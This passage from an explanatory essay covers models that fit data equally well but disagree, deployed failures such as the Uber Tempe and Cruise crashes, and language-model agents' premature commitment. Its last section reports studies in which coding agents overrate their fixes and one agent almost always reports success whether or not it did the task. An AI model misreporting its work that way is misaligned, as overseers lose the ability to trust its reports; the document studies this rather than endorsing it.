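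The team also analysed a simple neural network whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary inputs, yet their predictions are about as unrelated as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs can triple one network's error while barely affecting the other's, but an adversary has to choose the shift to suit the random weights of the network it harms. The result shows that hidden differences exist, but gives less evidence about how often ordinary changes would expose them.

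The image experiments test more natural changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from one shared starting point. They tested both groups on digitally corrupted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

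| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures only weakly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. The copies also disagreed on individual pictures more than their average accuracies suggest. Two ResNet copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary pictures of the kinds of object that ObjectNet includes, and on 50.9% of the pictures in ObjectNet itself. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Because there are so many possible labels, some of these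 disagreements are probably between two wrong answers.

The table also shows that underspecification had a small effect compared with the total loss of accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the copies differed from each other by only two or three. Most of the loss was common to all 50, so training another copy and picking the best would have recovered little of it.

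### Medical and language models

The same team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each familiar type of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one, so an engineer who checked calibration only on the familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either version.

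The evidence from a model that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied across ten versions of the model more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but accuracy on three others did not. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

In one health-record example, researchers trained 15 versions of a hospital model to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions covered three types of network, with five seeds for each, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should have made little difference to models that relied only on patients' physiology, but performance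 fell, and by different amounts in different versions. In two versions that differed only in the seed, the changes reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times in each.

A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. The model therefore didn't need to rely on the hospital's routine, and engineers could have removed that dependence without losing accuracy.

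Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. The team also measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions had learned a much stronger stereotype than others, but this hardly improved their accuracy.

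### Less disagreement in a prison risk tool

The largest differences in these experiments appeared on cases unlike the training data. Singh and Castillo measured disagreement within a single prison system, in Catalonia. Prisons there have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and its estimates inform parole decisions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases and trained simple scoring systems that add whole-number points for 43 characteristics. They tested these systems on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

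The search produced 78 models with nearly equal error on the training data. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for a randomly chosen person in the test group 91% of the time. If each model errs on about 35% of people, roughly the rate for single models in the study, the formula above would allow agreement as low as 54%. The models assigned quite different numbers of points to the same characteristics, but made many of the same errors.

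This is reassuring, but the 78 models did not all agree on just over 30% of the people. For that group, more than 500 people, the prediction depended on which model the prison used. A prisoner might reasonably care more about this figure than about the 91%. The search also admitted only models that treated demographic groups similarly and never lowered the score for a worse record, which Singh and Castillo suggest may have reduced disagreement. They didn't determine whether some near-optimal model outside the 78 would change a given person's prediction, so the true share of people whose prediction depends on the model could be higher.

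Most of the disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo propose to resolve them by giving each person the lowest score that any model assigns, so that someone is predicted to reoffend only if every model makes that prediction. They justify this with the legal principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favor of the accused.

| Method | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Balanced accuracy |
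|---|---|---|---|
| Single scoring system (average of ten) | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |
| RisCanvi as used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |

The policy hardly changes balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly. It mainly produces fewer false alarms but misses more reoffenders. Overall accuracy rises from 64.6% to 71.2%, largely because most people don't reoffend. The training data also contributed, probably by raising the single models' scores. They included people released from 2015 to 2018 only if they had reoffended, because the five-year wait was not yet over for the others.

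Whether it is right to use the lowest risk estimate depends on who would be harmed by an error. For the pump, the same policy would mean accepting the light rule's 1% probability of failure over the vibration rule's 95%, and running the pump.

### What drives disagreement, and how many models reveal it

Engineers can rarely list every near-optimal model, so they train a sample of models and compare those. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested how large the sample has to be. They used small decision trees, for which a program can list every near-optimal model. On records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, the program found more than two million such trees, with an ambiguity of 52%. A sample of 500 trees gave an ambiguity of 48%.

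How the models in the sample differ can matter more than how many there are. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the points had effectively random labels. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points and varied only the trees' settings, they found far less disagreement than the true amount. They came much closer with just 200 trees, each trained on its own random sample of those points. Tests on American employment data gave a similar result, but there they counted a tree as near-optimal if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best, and few engineers would treat models that far apart as interchangeable.

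Starting weights are an important source of disagreement among neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity* compares groups of 100 networks that differ only in their starting weights, only in the order of their training data, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks but more disagreement among them, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree.

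The coin-toss data also show a weakness in measures that count only yes-or-no predictions: they treat small and large differences in probability alike. Two models that put the pump's probability of failure at 49% and 51% give opposite answers, even though their estimates are almost the same. The light rule and the vibration rule also give opposite answers, but their estimates are 1% and 95%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses versions of the measures that distinguish these situations. Its version of ambiguity is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the models give for a case, averaged over cases. This would be 2 percentage points in the first example and 94 in the second.

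### Correcting models that disagree

Engineers can also use disagreement to find where a model needs correcting. If two models give clearly different average probabilities for the same group of cases, at most one of those averages can match how often the event happens. Haghighat and colleagues build on a method that Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein derived from this observation in 2023.

Suppose model A gives 200 pumps an average failure probability of 70%, model B gives them 40%, and 45% of them fail. A's predictions are 25 points too high on average, so engineers subtract 25 points from each. This lowers A's mean squared error on those pumps by 0.25², or 0.0625. Whenever two models' averages are 30 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 15 points or more, and correcting it lowers its mean squared error on those cases by at least 0.0225. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections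 must eventually end, which happens when the models no longer differ widely on any sizeable group of cases.

Two competent forecasters therefore can't keep disagreeing about a large share of cases if both accept the outcomes as evidence. This is a strong reply to the worry that choosing between equally accurate models is arbitrary, at least where there are many outcomes.

Haghighat and colleagues tried a version of the method on 25 models for each of four datasets, including COMPAS. Their program finds the pairs of models that disagree most and, in each pair, identifies the model with the larger error on the disputed cases. It then moves that model's predictions towards both the observed outcomes and the average of all 25 models, and keeps the change only if the error falls. Two models counted as disagreeing on a case when their probabilities differed by more than five percentage points.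 The rate of disagreement fell by between 91% and almost 100%, while accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. It is unsurprising that agreement improved much more than accuracy, because the program pulls the models towards a common average.

Models that nearly agree can still lead to different actions. The controller should stop the pump when the probability of failure exceeds 9.1%, so it would run the pump if a model predicted 8% and stop it if a model predicted 10%. Du, Ngo and Wu extended the reconciliation approach to such decisions in 2024. Haghighat and colleagues describe the method as adjusting predictions until they are calibrated on many overlapping groups at once, and object that this generally introduces additional bias. A disagreement this close to the cut-off matters little for the pump, because running it is worth +1.2 at a probability of 8% and −1 at 10%. Much more is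 at stake when one model predicts 1% and another predicts 95%.

The method needs outcomes from the disputed cases, so it is harder to apply when those cases are rare. With 200 pumps, the standard error of the observed failure rate is about 3.5 percentage points. With five, it is about 22, too large to distinguish 40% from 70%. The program that Haghighat and colleagues use skips a pair of models when too few cases are in dispute. Fewer cases are needed when the models' predictions are further apart, but the pump's log has no shift with vibration alone, so the method would leave both rules unchanged.

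### Mistakes that retrained models share

If retrained models conflict on a case, the data and training procedure did not settle it. Agreement is less informative because, as Frohnapfel and colleagues warn, a sample of models with no conflict may be too uniform. Models can also agree for different reasons, as the two pump rules do whenever both signals are on. In *The Impact of Stochasticity*, networks that made the same prediction often differed in which inputs had influenced it most, at least according to the estimation methods used.

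Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a stricter test than agreement alone. Their score is the distance between the models' average probability and 50%, minus the average amount each model's prediction moves when the input changes slightly. If the average probability is 80% and small changes move the predictions by 25 points, the score is 30 − 25 = 5, low enough that an auditor might send the case to a person. In tests on language models, using several models left fewer wrong predictions unchecked than using one, but sent moderately more cases for review. Fairly small groups of models did nearly as well as the full set. But as Banerjee and colleagues point out, models may agree and all be wrong, and a shared mistake that persists through small changes to the input will receive a high score.

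The logistic model of the pump relied on the light because the engineers had coded the light with larger numbers. Suppose they retrain the model 1,000 times, each time from zero weights and on a different random sample of the log. The proportion between the two weights stays the same across samples, so all 1,000 models predict that the pump will hold when it vibrates with the light off. Their self-consistency is 100%, although the log contains no evidence for that prediction.

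To expose the conflict, the engineers would have to vary how they coded the signals, because that choice broke the tie. D'Amour and colleagues suspect that varying choices such as the data representation and the training algorithm would reveal much larger sets of near-optimal models than changing the seed does. Varying them still would not reveal a cause that nobody logged, such as hot oil.

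## What happened when deployed systems acted on the wrong explanation?

The pump controller is imaginary, but several real systems have acted on one explanation of their data when another fit as well or better. Most of the documented cases involve driverless cars, because the cars log their sensor readings and predictions many times a second and American regulators require companies to report crashes. The case most like the pump comes from medicine, and researchers caught that error before any hospital acted on it.

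### A model that learned that asthma protects people

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One model, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

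Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But the low death rate was consistent with either asthma or intensive care protecting patients. Both explanations predict the same outcomes under usual care, but different outcomes if a hospital sends asthmatic patients home. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% without it, and that nearly all of them receive it. A model trained on these records will estimate their risk at about 5%. If a hospital sends them home because of that estimate, their risk will be 20%.

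Held-out records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The best one assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression, whose weights people can read. They could have corrected the asthma pattern in a network, but they could not tell what similar patterns it contained.

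Records of asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care would have shown which of the two explanations was right. In practice, medical knowledge was enough to tell once someone could see the rule. Caruana and colleagues' newer models also learned the rule that asthma lowers risk, but they display the effect of each input separately, so a doctor can find such a term and remove it.

### Two cars and one towed pickup

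On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had riders, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between the two trucks' orientations. It doesn't give the predicted path. Plausibly, the software predicted that the pickup would move in line with its own orientation, as vehicles under their own power do. The rival explanation was that the pickup would go wherever the tow truck pulled it. A few seconds of tracking should have distinguished the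 two, because the pickup kept following the tow truck.

If this reconstruction is right, the main cause was that the situation on the road differed from the software's training examples. Waymo calls the scenario rare but doesn't say how many towed vehicles its training data contained, or whether any were at such an angle.

The second collision is more informative than the first because it involved another Waymo car running the same software. That car was likely to repeat the first one's mistake, much as the 1,000 retrained pump models all relied on the light. When a human driver misjudges a towed pickup, by contrast, that is only weak evidence that the next driver will. Waymo began to install a fix nine days later and finished updating its fleet on January 12. KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* reports that the recall covered up to 444 vehicles.

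### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The timeline here comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

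| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
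| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The other explanation was that one person was walking steadily across the road. The positions the sensors measured could have distinguished this from a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The bicycle would stay about the same distance to the side of the car's path, while a person crossing the road would get closer with every reading. But whenever the software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

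The software also could not fully represent the right explanation. It assigned each object a goal based on its label, so it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their motion. It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had little excuse for leaving out mid-block crossing, since the company's operators sometimes met people doing it and their training covered it.

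The car continued at about 44 mph and planned to steer around what it had labelled a stationary object. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and two hand-written rules then controlled its response. One rule suppressed braking for a second, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. Under this rule, the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her. The other rule allowed the hardest permitted braking only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash. The car was moving at 39 mph when she began to steer, 0.02 seconds before impact.

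The braking rules removed a chance to reduce the force of the collision, but the wrong predictions had already used up most of the time available to brake. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. By the time the software placed the bicycle in the car's lane, the car could no longer stop in time.

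Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. The company then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. This suggests that the sensors had provided enough evidence, although a company's simulation of a crash it understands reveals little about other crashes.

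The NTSB found that the vehicle's system had reported no sensor failures. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including the decision to disable the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. It linked the wrong labels to a design that ignored jaywalkers and to the general difficulty of identifying objects. These findings don't establish how much it would have helped to train the system on better data, such as more examples of people pushing bicycles.

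### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath, and she suffered serious injuries.

Cruise (2024) published a redacted reconstruction of the events by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. At the moment of contact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects. These placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. The other possible explanation was a frontal impact that had left her under the car.

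The difference mattered because, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response based on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, but in others, including a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it was supposed to stop and stay still. A faulty map also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pullover rule was meant to take it, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position.

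The car had other evidence of the pedestrian's location. A wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after first contact and triggered the anti-lock brakes. The car moved off again 1.6 seconds later. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Once the car was moving, her body made a wheel slip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the resulting fault made the car stop early and that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software treated the slip as a mechanical problem without connecting it to a person.

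Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the crash. The sensors were working, but their view was blocked. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict the movements of other road users, but the decisive mistake seems to have come from the collision detector. Exponent says the detector compares sensor signals with a threshold and then checks tracked positions, which sounds more like engineered logic than a learned model. The software identified the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent found that this did not cause the pullover, because the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

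Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, while Koopman argues that the car had enough time to stop. Exponent's own calculations support Koopman, because they imply that the car could have avoided contact by braking when the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan had hit her.

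Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. The learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when the car arrived. But she then stopped in front of the Nissan. The predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only for conflicts with the car's own route.

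### Floodwater and school buses

The record of cases from 2025 and 2026 is less complete, but it shows that such problems have continued in a much larger fleet. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected a flooded road, slowed down and drove on. Floodwater swept it into a creek. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

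Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The water could have been shallow enough to drive through or deep enough to carry the car away. In deep water, slowing down only delays the loss of control, though it would be a sensible compromise if the only question were how rough the road was. Measuring the depth would have shown which explanation was right, and a flood warning or a comparison of the water's edge with a detailed map might have too.

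Waymo's description could mean that the software misjudged the depth or that its response rule did not require a stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, says Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA also describes a similar defect, in which a Waymo car may enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

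The school bus cases are more puzzling, because the relevant evidence was in plain view. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, since children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) acknowledges that its cars would sometimes stop, or begin to stop, and then proceed before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted the arm, as though the bus had finished. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles. Such a feature could conceivably have made a car move off too soon, but that is a guess.

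*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo in November 2025, cited 19 school bus violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Waymo said that it finished updating the affected cars that month. More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB opened an investigation to determine their probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been adequate (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update.

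Waymo's engineers may have faced the same problem as their software, since several explanations may fit the first few incidents. Engineers can test a diagnosis by fixing the suspected cause and seeing whether the incidents stop, but if the diagnosis is wrong, more incidents can happen on public roads.

### Separating a wrong reading from a dangerous response

The harm from a wrong explanation depends partly on how the system is designed to respond. If Cruise's car had been designed to stay still after any contact with a pedestrian, mistaking the October crash for a side impact would have caused no further injury. Cruise reports that its new software would have kept the car stationary. In the Tempe crash, harder braking in the last 1.2 seconds could have reduced the severity, but under Uber's limits it could not have prevented the collision. Preventing it required an earlier and better prediction,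 or an attentive operator.

| Case | What went wrong in the reading | What made it dangerous | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | Ambiguous records: asthma and intensive care went together | The plan to use predicted risk to decide whom to send home | Which other patterns the neural networks had learned |
| Towed pickup | Probably a scene unlike those in training | The cars planned their routes around the wrong prediction | The path predicted and the contents of the training data |
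| Uber | Unstable labels, and rules that discarded past positions and ignored jaywalking | Suppressed braking and a distracted operator | How far training data caused the wrong labels |
| Cruise | A blocked view and an inaccurate track | The pullover rule and a map error | How much of the collision detector was learned |
| Flooded road | Possibly a misjudged depth | Slowing without stopping | Whether the reading or the response was at fault |
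| School buses | Unknown | Moving off while the bus was still signalling | The cause, and why incidents continued after the update |

The pneumonia model is the only clear example of the problem the pump illustrates, where a model learns from records that cannot separate two explanations. In the Uber and Cruise crashes, the vehicles had collected evidence that favored the right explanation, but their software discarded it or did not use it. More training examples might have improved how Uber's software labeled objects, but would not have changed the rule that deleted an object's history.

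The crash reports also leave it unclear how confident the systems were. The NTSB's timeline, for example, lists labels and paths without probabilities. If the rule for pulling over used only the most likely impact location, a car would have pulled over whether it gave a side impact a probability of 99% or 51%. The 99% estimate would have been overconfident, while the 51% estimate would have been reasonable and the fault would have been in a rule that ignored the uncertainty.

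### Why these cases do not give a rate

Detailed investigations show that a system can act on a wrong explanation even when no part is broken, and how the error develops moment by moment. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators choose cases by their outcomes. Nobody writes a report when software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will turn but the cyclist is too far away for the error to matter, or on the many occasions when the software chooses correctly between two plausible explanations.

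NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, covers 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five involved a collision with one, and three of those collisions caused injury. In all five collisions, the Cruise vehicle had taken action to avoid the pedestrian. The figures amount to about one collision for every 223 reported conflicts, but this isn't a rate per mile, and it doesn't separate collisions caused by a wrong explanation from those that no driver could have avoided.

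The investigation that Cruise published described the October crash as the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's count of three injuries may cover a different period or include other kinds of driving. Even if the figure of one injury in five million miles is correct, a single event is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

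Using past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that the narrower problem behind the recall could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is more than one car would drive in its lifetime, but NHTSA reported in 2025 that Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that pace, an error as rare as Cruise's would happen once every 5 to 50 weeks.

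Miles are also the wrong denominator for many of these errors. To interpret the 19 school bus violations in Austin, we would need to know how many times Waymo cars had met a stopped school bus. NHTSA could infer only that earlier incidents were likely, given the fleet's mileage. Uber's test cars had travelled the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, but presumably nobody crossed in front of the car on most of those trips. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mentions 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's cars in autonomous mode, but most were minor rear-end collisions, which are little help in predicting how the software would respond to a jaywalker.

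These cases do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In its own research, Waymo found that its cars had significantly fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities. A fleet can have fewer crashes overall and still make some mistakes that an attentive person would not.

Harm can also go unreported when it is hard to trace to a model. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatic patients home, some of them would have died, but because some pneumonia patients always die, no single death would have shown that the model was at fault. A car that drags a pedestrian, by contrast, attracts investigators within hours.

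## Do language-model agents commit too early to one reading?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and picks the next action. Suppose such an agent operated the pump. It could face several situations in which two explanations fit everything it has seen. An operator's message, "make sure the pump is ready for tonight", could be a request to test the pump or to switch it on. If the pump doesn't respond to the start command, the command may have failed by chance, or someone may have changed the control software. The control panel could belong to the real plant or to a training simulator.

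Unlike the controller with its fixed log, an agent can collect more evidence as it works. But before each step, it also rereads everything it has written so far. If it begins by assuming the panel is a simulator, it will reread that assumption alongside each new result.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how models perform when they have to start before receiving the whole task. In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will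 answer three hours and have to change that later.

The researchers split 600 instructions of six kinds in this way and ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Scores dropped even though models had several chances to answer, with each conversation ending as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

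Each model attempted each task ten times. When tasks were split, the score on a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good runs and bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models could often still solve the split tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models guessing missing details, answering early and then relying too heavily on those answers.

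One of their further tests supports this explanation. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received all the pieces in one message and 59% when they arrived separately. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, it scored 77%. That message contained the whole task, so the remaining gap probably came from the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. *MAIGO* (2026) also identifies contamination from the model's earlier replies as the main failure. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Both could be right, since a model may misread the user at first, and its mistaken reply may then distort later ones.

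The harm came from the model keeping its early guess after the simulated user had revealed the missing fact. Guessing early can be reasonable, since someone who asks a vague question may prefer a quick answer over a list of clarifying questions, and the simulated user kept revealing facts whether or not the model asked for them.

### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss of accuracy shrank from 39% to 33% and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

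In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of Laban's tasks and tested eight models on them. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the models received the whole task in one message and 55.4% when they received it in pieces. The table shows how accuracy changed for three of the models.

| Model | Maths | Programming | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
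| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Laban's, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply. Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on split database tasks, though they differ greatly in ability. This suggests that something in the test, perhaps the scoring rule, limited all five scores.

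In another version, the user proposed a change and then rejected it, for example by considering two bags instead of four and then staying with four. Accuracy fell by another eight points, though a little over half of that drop also occurred when the user just asked two harmless questions about the task. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail. A reading can therefore influence a model even after the user has ruled it out.

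*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes tests in which users revealed details gradually, corrected them and switched tasks. Performance again fell less on programming. GPT-5.5 dropped from 99% to 80.5% on maths problems, but only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks out of 50, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Three other models scored zero on the software tasks, but agents on those tasks often ran out of permitted tool calls, so the zeros are poor evidence of misreading. Code may be easier because an agent can reread the files and run the program, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on its earlier replies.

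The problem also seems fixable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents, and at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy when the question came in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a task given in pieces as they would answer the complete task. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

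### Agents that misjudge their own work

A wrong guess would do less harm if agents could tell when their work was likely to be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks. An agent wrote a fix, and a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

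Overconfidence is more likely to show on hard tasks, since a forecaster who always says 70% would look too cautious on easy ones. But the estimates also barely separated fixes that worked from fixes that failed. Given one of each, the reviewing agents would rate the working fix higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Agents were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they made their estimates before any work began, though the difference could be due to chance. In one case, an agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. Another agent, which also read a plausible-looking fix, gave it 82%, and the fix failed. Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three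 quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates less inflated. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. For the other two models, it seemed to lower them more for bad fixes. Consulting several models did not help much either. Before work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

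*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that such overconfidence can arise when an agent takes the fact that its commands worked as evidence that it did the task correctly. It tested an agent on business software that rejected badly formed commands but did not flag bad business decisions. The agent once decided, with no evidence in the company's system, that damaged LED boards had to be stored in a fridge. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly.

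### How many failures should change an agent's mind?

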